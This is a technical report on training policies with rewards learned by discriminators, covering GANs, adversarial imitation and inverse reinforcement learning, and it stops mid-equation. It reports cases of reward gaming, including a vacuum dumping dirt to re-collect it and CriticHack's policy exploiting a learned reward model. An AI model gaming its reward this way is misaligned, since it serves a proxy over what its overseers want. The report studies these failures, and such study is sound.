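# Learning reward functions from discriminators trained on sampled alternatives

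## What a discriminator reward is and why anyone needs one

A discriminator reward is a score from one machine-learning system that engineers use to train another. They collect examples of what they want and other examples for contrast, and fit a classifier to tell the two apart. Then they train a robot or a text generator to produce results that the classifier scores highly. The method is meant for goals that people can recognise on sight but can't easily write as a formula.

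One of these goals is draping a cloth over a box. Anyone who looks at the result can tell whether the cloth hangs smoothly or has bunched up, but this is harder for a program to judge from camera images. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a robot arm this task with images of 84 by 84 pixels, or about 21,000 colour values each. No short formula over those values defines "smooth, without wrinkles", and the values all change when the light does. For comparison, the team also trained a policy on a hand-written reward, the distance between the gripper and its target position. The robot scored well on that reward by moving the gripper to the right place in a straight line, but it left the cloth undraped because no straight-line path drapes it.

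### Policies, rewards and classifiers

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) defines its terms for robots. The state is how the world is at a given moment, such as where the cloth, the box and the arm are. The robot usually can't observe the state directly, so it works from observations such as camera images. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. When the system being trained writes text, the policy is the language model and its actions are the words. A reward is a number attached to each step, higher for better results.

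Training runs the policy, records the rewards and adjusts the policy to increase them. It maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$, where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, maximising this sum amounts to maximising the chance of success. Only the reward carries information about what the person wanted, so if it is wrong, more training makes the policy better at something the person did not want.

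A classifier sorts inputs into categories. With two categories, it usually returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the input belongs to the first. It learns from labelled examples by reducing a penalty for confident mistakes. For an input from the first category, the penalty for a score $D$ is $-\log D$, which is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. For an input from the second category, the penalty is $-\log(1-D)$. A discriminator is a classifier whose first category holds the positive examples, which show what is wanted, and whose second holds the alternatives.

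### The trouble with writing the reward by hand

Engineers often write rewards by hand, which can be easy in a simulator because the program has every position and speed available. For a standard simulated walker, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual reward, which gives credit for staying up and moving forward and subtracts for effort. On a real robot, somebody has to measure those quantities first. Ibarz and colleagues describe a door-opening project that used an inertial sensor to track the angle of the door and its handle, and a walking project that used motion capture to measure the robot's speed. Other tasks need other equipment. Engineers could instead hand-build a vision system to compute the reward from camera images, but, as Singh and colleagues observe, learning from images was supposed to make such a system unnecessary.

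A reward can also be easy to compute and still be the wrong one. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats the textbook case of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for picking up dirt, and so can score very well by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. Engineers mostly find and fix such mistakes by training a policy, watching what it does and editing the formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed work on self-driving cars, and all eight teams that explained how they had arrived at their rewards had used trial and error.

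Language models now do much of that editing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. It reports that such rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. Saving tuning time is therefore a weaker argument for learned rewards than it was a few years ago. The better argument is that code is limited in what it can express. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the formula that comes with the task, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both co-authored the study. But the team also scripted policies that hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable reward on walking and crawling, so the formula is at least partly at fault, not just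 odd training runs.

A person could instead judge every result, but a single robot training run passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, far more than anyone will label. Or the robot could copy a demonstrator's actions directly. The Stanford CS 224R course slides *Learning Rewards* list the drawbacks: copying involves no reasoning about outcomes, the demonstrator's body may move differently from the robot's, and for some tasks nobody can provide a demonstration. A discriminator extends a modest amount of human judgement to every state the policy reaches, including states no person has looked at, and this accounts for most of the method's appeal and most of its risk.

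### From generated images to trained behaviour

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the best-known system that trains one network on another's score, the generative adversarial network (GAN), as a way of generating realistic data such as images. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that each image it receives is real rather than generated. Training alternates between one or more steps that make the discriminator better at telling the two apart and a step that changes the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real. If $x$ is a real image, $G(z)$ is an image generated from random numbers $z$, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate, the discriminator's updates raise $\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$ and the generator's updates lower it.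 The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In the ideal case, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator returns ½ for every image.

A GAN's generator passes its image directly to the discriminator, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each of the generator's weights. A robot's motor command acts through friction, gravity and a piece of cloth before anything appears on camera, and nobody has the derivative of that process. The policy therefore receives the discriminator's score as a reward and has to find better actions by trial and error. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trained a discriminator to separate an expert's states and actions from the policy's, and used reinforcement learning to make the policy's harder to tell from the expert's.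 Fu and colleagues then let a person supply examples of the finished outcome instead of full demonstrations, leaving the policy to work out how to achieve it.

The discriminator's score also matters more here than in image generation, because the goal is a policy that acts in a world and the score stands in for a reward that nobody could write. For the cloth, it is the system's only definition of "draped". Arbital's *Reward engineering*, a note by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, places GANs in a wider family of methods that replace a hard-to-optimise objective with a learned proxy. Christiano expected such proxies to matter most where the real objective is human judgement and consulting it is expensive.

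### The loop

Versions differ in detail, but they share five steps.

1. Collect positive examples. Singh and colleagues supplied 80 images of success for each of their real-robot tasks.
2. Sample alternatives. A person can stage failures on purpose, or the system can take whatever the policy has done so far: cloth still in the gripper, cloth on the table, cloth in a heap on one side of the box.
3. Train the discriminator to give the positive examples high scores and the alternatives low ones.
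4. Optimise the policy on the score. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the success probability, which often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal. Others apply a cut-off. *PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning method tested on insertion and assembly tasks, gives a reward of 1 when the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.
5. Repeat or stop. Either return to step 2 with the policy's latest attempts and retrain the discriminator, or leave the discriminator as it is and train the policy until it no longer improves.

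Luo and colleagues do steps 1 to 3 once, before any policy trains on the score, and then keep the classifier frozen. An operator steers the robot by remote control and typically records 200 positive and 1,000 negative data points, which takes about five minutes. The resulting classifier is generally more than 95% accurate on an evaluation set, and the team can collect further examples where it errs. That accuracy is less impressive if the evaluation set has the same five-to-one mix, because a classifier that rejected everything would then be right 83% of the time. The figure also describes images like the ones the operator collected, whereas training pushes the policy toward any images that score high, including unfamiliar ones. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, state the general limit that a success verdict can reject only the kinds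 of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

A co-trained discriminator is retrained repeatedly as the policy learns. In each round of the method of Fu and colleagues, the policy runs, its states are added to the alternatives, the discriminator is retrained, and the policy trains on the new score. Because the policy supplies these alternatives, nobody has to stage failures. A trick that earns a high score in one round appears among the alternatives in the next, which tends to lower its score. The drawback is that the reward keeps changing while the policy learns, and according to the Stanford slides, this kind of training can be unstable.

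*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) argues that the two approaches make opposite errors. A reward fitted once to a fixed dataset can wildly overrate states unlike any in that dataset, and policies exploit this. A discriminator trained alongside the policy can learn to separate the two sources by something irrelevant, such as the lighting, and then it gives low reward to everything the policy does, including good attempts.

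### What the labels record

The designer must also choose whether a label records a person's judgement, such as whether an image shows a draped cloth, or the image's source, which is either the example set or the policy. This choice is easy to miss because the code looks almost identical either way. Source labels need no annotation, since the computer already has that information, and GANs and adversarial imitation learning both rely on them.

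Labelling images by whether they came from the policy is also a poor substitute for judging success once the policy gets good. Early in training the policy nearly always fails, so the images that came from the policy are mostly the images of failure. Later many of its attempts succeed, but the discriminator still trains on them as alternatives. Xu and Denil conclude that one should treat the policy's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

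What the score means depends on how the training images were labeled. Suppose the discriminator returns 0.5 for an image of the cloth. If a person judged the training images, 0.5 means the classifier gives even odds that the cloth is draped. If the labels instead record whether each image came from the policy or the positive examples, and training used equal numbers of each, 0.5 means that such an image is about as common among the policy's attempts as among the positive examples. A policy that had mastered the task would get this score. In this case, the score reflects a density ratio, which is how much more probable an outcome is among the positive examples than among the alternatives, and doesn't separately measure success.

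A classifier trained on human-judged labels can still be updated during learning. Singh and colleagues kept retraining theirs as the robot learned, while a person judged between 25 and 75 of the robot's own images per run. Their most successful variant combined those judgements with labels based on where each image came from.

Liang and colleagues count 114 methods that use large pretrained models to assess robot behaviour, many of which can judge a new task from a written instruction. *PAKT* still trains a separate classifier for each of its four tasks, because success looks so different from one to the next. Pretraining also does not remove the basic difficulty of training on a learned score. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a robot policy on a learned reward model's score raised its success rate and also the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer. Anyone considering training on such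 a score needs to know whether examples and alternatives can specify the goal at all, where the method has worked, and how it fails.

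## What the discriminator's score measures

If a classifier fits its training data as well as any function could, its score for an outcome has an exact formula that depends only on how common the outcome is among the positive examples and how common it is among the alternatives. The formula has no term for whether anyone would want the outcome.

### The best possible discriminator

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of outcome $x$ among the positive examples and $q(x)$ its probability among the alternatives, and suppose training uses equal numbers of each. With the penalties from the previous section, $-\log D$ for a positive example and $-\log(1-D)$ for an alternative, the discriminator minimises

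$$-\sum_x \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big].$$

A perfectly flexible discriminator can set its score for each outcome separately, so each term has its own minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1-D(x))$, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues prove this in their first proposition about adversarial networks. Counting gives the same answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 positive examples and 100 of 1,000 alternatives show a certain outcome. Of the 1,000 images showing it, 900 are positive examples, so the best score for those images is 0.9.

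The log-odds of a probability $D$ are $\log\,(D/(1-D))$. Substituting $D^*$ for $D$ gives $\log\,(p(x)/q(x))$, the logarithm of the density ratio. Most classifier networks compute the log-odds and then convert them into a score between 0 and 1, so the log-odds are available without extra computation.

Take a robot arm that has to put a mug on a coaster, with a camera that photographs the end of each attempt. The positive examples are photographs from a person steering the arm, who misses the coaster one time in ten. The alternatives are photographs of the policy's own attempts, some of which end with the arm between the camera and the mug. (Learning from finished outcomes like these is the idea behind the event-based control of Fu and colleagues.)

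| Outcome | $p$ (examples) | $q$ (alternatives) | $D^*$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Mug beside coaster | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.143 | −1.79 |
| Arm hiding the mug | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −∞ |

These scores depend on the alternatives. Suppose the alternatives come from a much worse policy, which never hits the coaster, leaves the mug beside it 2% of the time and hides the mug the other 98%. A mug beside the coaster then scores 0.1/0.12, or 0.83. The same failure now scores well because the alternatives contain so few examples of it. If the policy instead becomes exactly as good as the person, so that $q$ equals $p$, then $D^*$ is $p/2p$, or 0.5, for hits and misses alike. The same photograph of a mug on a coaster therefore scores 0.9 in the original case, 1 against the much worse policy and 0.5 against the equally good one. The score measures how much an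 outcome resembles the examples relative to the chosen alternatives, so the choice of alternatives (the subject of the next section) is part of the definition of the goal.

The formula is undefined for outcomes that occur in neither set. If no photograph shows the mug upside down on the coaster, $D^*$ is 0/0 for that outcome, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined there. A neural network still returns a number for such an image, but the training objective does not directly determine it. The number depends on how the network generalises, and a policy that reaches such an outcome still receives that number as reward.

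The minus infinity in the table is also an idealisation. Ho and Ermon point out that a finite set of demonstrations leaves out nearly everything a good demonstrator could have done. Taken literally, the formula would give the lowest possible score to every state and action missing from the recordings. Real discriminators avoid this because they give similar inputs similar scores. In practice, the score is therefore a smoothed version of the density ratio, and it can be wrong where the network treats the wrong inputs as similar.

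If the labels record human judgements, the same algebra holds, but $p$ describes the images a person labelled as successes and $q$ describes the images they labelled as failures. The score then no longer drifts to 0.5 as the policy improves.

### An older use of the same idea

Four years before adversarial networks, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used a classifier of this kind to fit models that assign each possible image a weight rather than a probability. Turning weights into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over all possible images, which is too large to compute. Their method generates noise from a distribution with a known formula and trains a classifier to separate real data from the noise. The classifier's log-odds are an estimate of $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ is the noise distribution. Since $q$ is known, adding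 $\log q$ gives an estimate of $\log p$ without computing the sum.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen's longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), shows how the best score depends on class sizes, which also applies to rewards. With $\nu$ alternatives for every positive example, the best score becomes $p/(p+\nu q)$, which lowers all the log-odds by $\log \nu$. Luo and colleagues' operators typically collect five alternatives per example, which would lower the score of the mug on the coaster from 0.9 to 0.64. *PAKT*'s cut-off of 0.85 would accept the mug with balanced classes but reject it with this mix, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the class sizes.

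The noise distribution must also have nonzero probability wherever the data distribution does, or the classifier cannot recover the data distribution there. If the noise is too unlike the data, classification becomes so easy that the system may learn little about the data's structure. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore recommend using many noise samples that resemble the data.

Estimation works even when the noise has exactly the same distribution as the data. For models that already produce proper probabilities, using equal amounts of data and such noise gives an estimation error with twice the smallest variance theoretically achievable in large samples. Using ten times as much noise as data reduces this to 1.1 times. The ideal classifier returns the same score for every input in this case, but the statistician knows $q$ and can infer from a ratio of 1 everywhere that $p$ equals $q$. Someone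 who uses the score as a reward discards $q$, so the reward is the same for every input.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the earlier method's fixed noise makes learning slow dramatically once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables. Their generator instead supplies alternatives that keep getting closer to the data. However, the generator's distribution usually has no known formula, so there is no $\log q$ to add back.

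### What maximising the score does to a policy

In the mug example, with the discriminator frozen at the scores in the table, let $r$ be the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces after training. A policy that maximises only the expected log-odds should put the mug on the coaster every time. Many reinforcement-learning methods also add a bonus for entropy, $H(r) = -\sum_x r(x)\log r(x)$, which is higher when the policy spreads its behaviour over more outcomes. If that bonus has a weight of 1, the best $r$ is proportional to $p/q$, which gives 98.2% on the coaster, 1.8% beside it and none with the mug hidden.

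Training has raised the policy's hit rate from 10% to above the person's 90%. After the discriminator is retrained on the new behaviour, a hit scores 0.48 and a miss scores 0.85, because misses are now rarer in the policy's attempts than in the demonstrations. The reward therefore favours missing the coaster. A policy that fully maximised this new reward, with the same bonus, would go back to missing most of the time (86%).

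Smaller steps prevent this swinging, and one way to keep them small is to charge the policy for departing from its previous behaviour. The usual charge is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) = \sum_x r(x)\log\,(r(x)/q(x))$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If this takes the place of the entropy bonus, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_r[\log p] + H(r) \;=\; -\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p).$$

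The $\log q$ terms cancel, so the best $r$ is $p$, with 90% hits and 10% misses. The policy therefore reproduces the person's error rate.

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that if the discriminator stays optimal as the policy changes, the log-odds reward also makes the policy minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, without an added penalty. Here $q$ is the policy's current distribution. The average log-odds over the policy's own behaviour are $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] + H(q)$, so the score already contains an entropy term. A further entropy bonus makes the policy more random than the examples. At full weight, the mug policy would settle at 75% hits and 25% misses.

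When the policy matches the demonstrator, the log-odds are zero for hits and misses alike, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them. This is the intended result of co-training, but it makes the final discriminator useless for training a second policy from scratch. Nothing in the co-training pushes the first policy beyond the demonstrator's skill, either.

Much of actual training takes place near this flat region. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) tracked the log density ratios of the states and actions their policies visited in a miniature version of the game Space Invaders. Many of the log ratios were between −1 and 0, which corresponds to scores between 0.27 and 0.5. They associate a tail reaching to about −2 with near-random play. They treat estimating the ratio and converting it into a reward as separate steps,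 and the conversion considerably affects whether training works. The section on training covers the conversion formulas.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

A mug photograph is one outcome, but a demonstration of walking is a long sequence of states and actions. Ho and Ermon handle this by describing a policy through its occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s\mid\pi),$$

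which adds up how often the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later steps counting for less. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure has matched the expert. This is no longer true if the discriminator sees only states, since, as Ghasemipour and colleagues note, two different policies can visit the same states equally often.

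Generative adversarial imitation learning alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, and limits the size of each policy update. Ho and Ermon define $D$ to be high for the policy's samples, the reverse of the convention used here, so $D$ in their equations corresponds to $1-D$ in this report.

To see what this minimises, put the best discriminator back into its own objective. With $p$ and $q$ now standing for the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy, scaled to sum to 1, and $m = (p+q)/2$ for their average, the result is

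$$-\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The last two terms together are the Jensen–Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it (other authors halve it). It is zero when the distributions are equal and can't exceed $2\log 2$, about 1.39. In the mug example it is 0.77, but $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite because the policy sometimes hides the mug and the person never does. The full objective is this divergence minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the policy's action choices, though Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on all but one of their tasks.

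"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tests the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. It mainly compares the method with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. On the harder physics tasks, the adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. The adversarial method also needed many simulated steps, about as many as the expert policies had needed to learn from the true reward.

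Matching the distribution works better than copying the actions, even though a perfect version of either would reproduce the expert. One possible reason is the direction of the divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ penalises a policy heavily for doing things the expert never does and only mildly for leaving out some of the expert's habits. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which behavioural cloning resembles, penalises omissions instead. If demonstrators pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy with limited flexibility that tries to cover both routes may steer into the obstacle. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that copying either route is enough for many tasks. They find that behavioural cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning both often interpolate between the routes, and they recommend $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

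Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the other candidate explanation, that the advantage comes from matching the states the expert visits. They built an adversarial method that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and compared it with one that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. On a simulated running robot with four demonstrations, the two scored 7,924 and 8,043, while behavioural cloning scored −62. The pattern held across four simulated bodies, with three training runs per setting. On tasks like these, the direction of the divergence explains little of the advantage over behavioural cloning. But their experts had essentially one way of moving, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment does not settle the case of the two routes around the obstacle.

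### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

So far the discriminator has been a device for matching distributions. There is another way to read the same training process, as an attempt to work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations and infers a reward that would explain them. Its maximum-entropy version assumes that the demonstrator produces a trajectory $\tau$, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, with probability

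$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau)),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory. A trajectory worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely, so the model allows for mistakes but expects costly ones to be rare. The constant $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(R(\tau))$ over every trajectory the world permits, and for a robot nobody can compute it directly. It is the same scaling problem that noise-contrastive estimation set out to solve.

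Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that one form of adversarial training is exactly a form of this inference. A policy that chooses actions at random reports the probability of each choice, so the probability $q(\tau)$ of its trajectory is available, apart from factors due to the environment that cancel in the comparison. They build this known quantity into the discriminator and leave only the reward to be learned:

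$$D(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau))}{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau)) + q(\tau)}.$$

The proof has three parts.

1. Treat $Z$ as an adjustable number and choose the value that minimises the discriminator's penalty. That value is a standard estimate of the intractable sum: an average of $\exp(R(\tau))$ over sampled trajectories, each weighted by the inverse of how likely the sampling was to produce it.
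2. With $Z$ at that value, differentiate the discriminator's penalty with respect to the parameters of $R$. The result is identical to the derivative of the maximum-entropy objective, so each discriminator update is also an update of the inferred reward.
3. Take the log-odds of this $D$, which are $R(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$. Averaged over the policy's trajectories, they equal the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, minus a constant. That is the objective the maximum-entropy method gives its policy.

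The formula for $D$ is the noise-contrastive one, with the policy as the noise distribution. Because the formula includes $q$ again, the learned part no longer has to become constant. The discriminator is optimal when $\exp(R(\tau))/Z$ equals the demonstrator's distribution, regardless of the current policy. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence could also make training more stable.

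If we treat the whole attempt in the mug example as a single choice, the learned reward is, up to a constant, $\log p$, which is −0.11 for a hit and −2.30 for a miss. The gap of 2.20 remains after the policy matches the person. A new policy that maximised this reward with no entropy bonus would hit the coaster every time, and so do better than the person. That improvement depends on the model's assumption that the person's misses were mistakes.

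Ho and Ermon also started from inverse reinforcement learning. They showed that inferring a reward and then optimising a policy for it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and designed their method to find such a policy directly. Their discriminator has no special structure and does not use the policy's probabilities. Finn and colleagues point out that the reward stays implicit in such a discriminator and cannot be recovered, so the policy is the only useful output. *f-IRL* (2020) extends the point to related adversarial methods that minimise other divergences.

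### When the discriminator yields a reusable reward

Scoring whole trajectories works badly in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a discriminator trained on them overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal. They moved the structure down to single steps:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

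Here $f$ is a learned function and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's reward is the log-odds, $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is ½ and this reward is zero everywhere, as before. But $f$ is then $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the log of the expert's action probabilities, which is not constant. In the maximum-entropy setting, this equals the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the expert can typically expect from that state.

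Training a new policy on $f$ would work in the original environment but could fail if the environment changes. The advantage rewards the action the expert took in each state, and that action depended on where the walls were.

Behind this lies an ambiguity that no amount of data from a single environment removes. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

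where $s'$ is the next state. The additions cancel along any trajectory except at its ends, so the best policy stays the same. This is reward shaping, and engineers use it deliberately to speed up learning. For someone inferring a reward it's a nuisance, because every choice of $\Phi$ explains an optimal expert's demonstrations equally well. If the learned function sees only $s$ and $a$, it has to absorb the bonus for the next state into the action that used to lead there. Move a wall so that the action leads elsewhere, and the function still pays out for it.

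Fu, Luo and Levine therefore split $f$ into two learned parts,

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s),$$

so that $h$ can soak up the shaping and $g$ can hold the reward. They prove that at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, under some conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the environment must be deterministic, and its states must be connected closely enough for the two parts to be separable. The restriction to states is unavoidable if the reward has to work under every possible change of dynamics, since they also prove that only a state-only reward can do that. This excludes tasks where part of what people want is in the actions themselves, such as saving effort.

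In an artificial world with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and still produced optimal behaviour after the team changed which states the actions led to. A version that could see actions did only slightly better than random after the same change. The team also trained on a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the recovered $g$ learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, far below the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. The policy copied from generative adversarial imitation learning scored −59 and did not move forward.

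The restriction also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. In ordinary imitation of a running robot, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning scored 1,643 on the same task and performed about as well as the unrestricted version overall, so the structured discriminator offers little to someone who only needs one policy in one environment.

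The ambiguity comes from the problem itself, not from adversarial training. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early result for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. Matching the expert's average feature totals is enough to imitate the expert, but it doesn't determine the weights. Reducing the ambiguity takes more varied demonstrations, not just more of them. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent work has shown that watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve it. The paper presents algorithms for choosing the environments, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they require. Its approach suits cases where the environment is easy to rearrange but the expert's time is limited. An engineer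 who wants a mug-placing reward to work on a different robot arm might do better to record the expert on two different arms than to record twice as many attempts on one.

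## Choosing the examples and the alternatives

The positive examples and the alternatives together define the goal, and the positive examples take most of the human effort. Alternatives are easier to produce and easier to neglect, but the choice of alternatives can greatly affect the result. A simulated four-legged robot got most of the way to its goal when it learned from one kind, but hardly got closer when it learned from another.

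### What an example shows and leaves out

A full demonstration records every state on the way to the goal, and often the actions too. It is the natural choice when how the task is done matters, as in walking (usually demonstrated with motion clips) or setting a mug down gently. But someone has to perform the whole task, and the policy copies that person's route and habits even if the designer cared only about the result.

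A photograph of the finished result doesn't specify how to achieve it. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out that people can supply such examples even for tasks they don't know how to solve, for instance by using two arms where the robot has one or by searching the internet for pictures. In simulation, they used 200 success states to define each of seven manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail. In another test, the object the robot had to reach changed size between attempts, so the robot could never reproduce an example image exactly, but the policy still learned to reach the object.

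Success states can also come from demonstrations. The Stanford CS 224R slides describe a project that recorded 50 demonstrations and used their final states as the classifier's positive examples. A policy trained on the classifier's score succeeded 62% of the time, against 26% for a policy that copied the demonstrations. The first policy also started with the demonstrations in its stored experience and then practised, so the difference can't be attributed to the score alone.

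A photograph can't express anything that it doesn't show, such as whether the arm dropped the mug or placed it. A backflip starts and ends with the robot upright, so a picture of the end state would reward standing still. There is also a less obvious gap, which concerns how likely each state is to count as a success. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{success}\mid s) = \frac{p(s\mid \text{success})}{p_U(s)}\,P_U(\text{success}).$$

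Here $p_U(s)$ is how often the person who supplied the examples was in state $s$, whether or not they succeeded, and $P_U(\text{success})$ is their overall success rate. The photographs provide the numerator, but nobody records the denominator. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier methods, including the one by Fu and colleagues, implicitly assume that the person visits each state as often as the robot does.

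Their example is a cleaning task. People tend to put things away on a shelf at eye level, while a robot may work mostly near the ground. Suppose 80% of the success photographs show the eye-level shelf and 20% show a low one. In the robot's data, the eye-level shelf appears 10% of the time and the low one 30%. The ratios of success frequency to robot frequency are 8 and 0.67, so the method treats the eye-level shelf as twelve times as likely to count as tidy, although the person would accept either.

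Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a worst-case version, in which the policy must do well whatever the person's habits were. They prove that this amounts to minimising the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_s (\sqrt{p(s)}-\sqrt{r(s)})^2$, between the success examples $p$ and the states $r$ that the policy visits. The policy is therefore trained to reach many of the examples instead of only the easiest ones, so a few mislabelled photographs do less damage. But this is distribution matching again, and at a distance of zero the robot would use the eye-level shelf 80% of the time because the person did.

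A set of success photographs covers one task. To cover many tasks, a designer can pair each goal state with an instruction and train a discriminator that takes both as input. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) did this in a grid world of coloured blocks, with 990 instructions such as putting a red circle north of a blue square. They defined "north of" to mean the adjacent square, which the discriminator had to learn from the pairs. The policy did as well on a held-out 10% of the instructions as on the rest.

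They then made the red squares immovable. The policy's success rate on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further on the frozen discriminator's score raised it to 69.3%. The discriminator was still useful because the change affected how to achieve the goals but did not change the goals.

The method needs many pairs. The policy reached 60% success with 8,000 of them, and the best results took more than 100,000. A second task asked for shapes built from blocks, with 36 instructions and about 390 million correct arrangements, of which the team used 100,000 as examples. They wrote no reward function for this task and judged 200 attempts by eye. The policy built the right shape in 58% of the attempts, with success falling from 92% with four blocks on the grid to 24% with eight. A program generated all the pairs, because nobody could collect that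 many by hand, and they still show only end states.

### Every step, a set time or at least once

A photograph of success does not specify when the robot should be in that state, or for how long. A robot on a unicycle has to keep its balance throughout, whereas a thrown block has to hit its target only once. In variational inverse control with events, Fu and colleagues make this an explicit choice. They treat success as an event that happens at step $t$ with probability $p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the designer picks one of three "queries":

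- ALL: the event should happen at every step.
- AT: it should happen at a chosen step.
- ANY: it should happen at least once before the attempt ends.

Under ALL, the reward at each step is the logarithm of the event's probability, so adding up the rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities. AT uses the same reward but pays it only at the chosen step. ANY needs a different rule. Let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the log-probability that the event happens at step $t$ or later. Then

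$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Big(p(e_t{=}1\mid s_t,a_t) + p(e_t{=}0\mid s_t,a_t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big),$$

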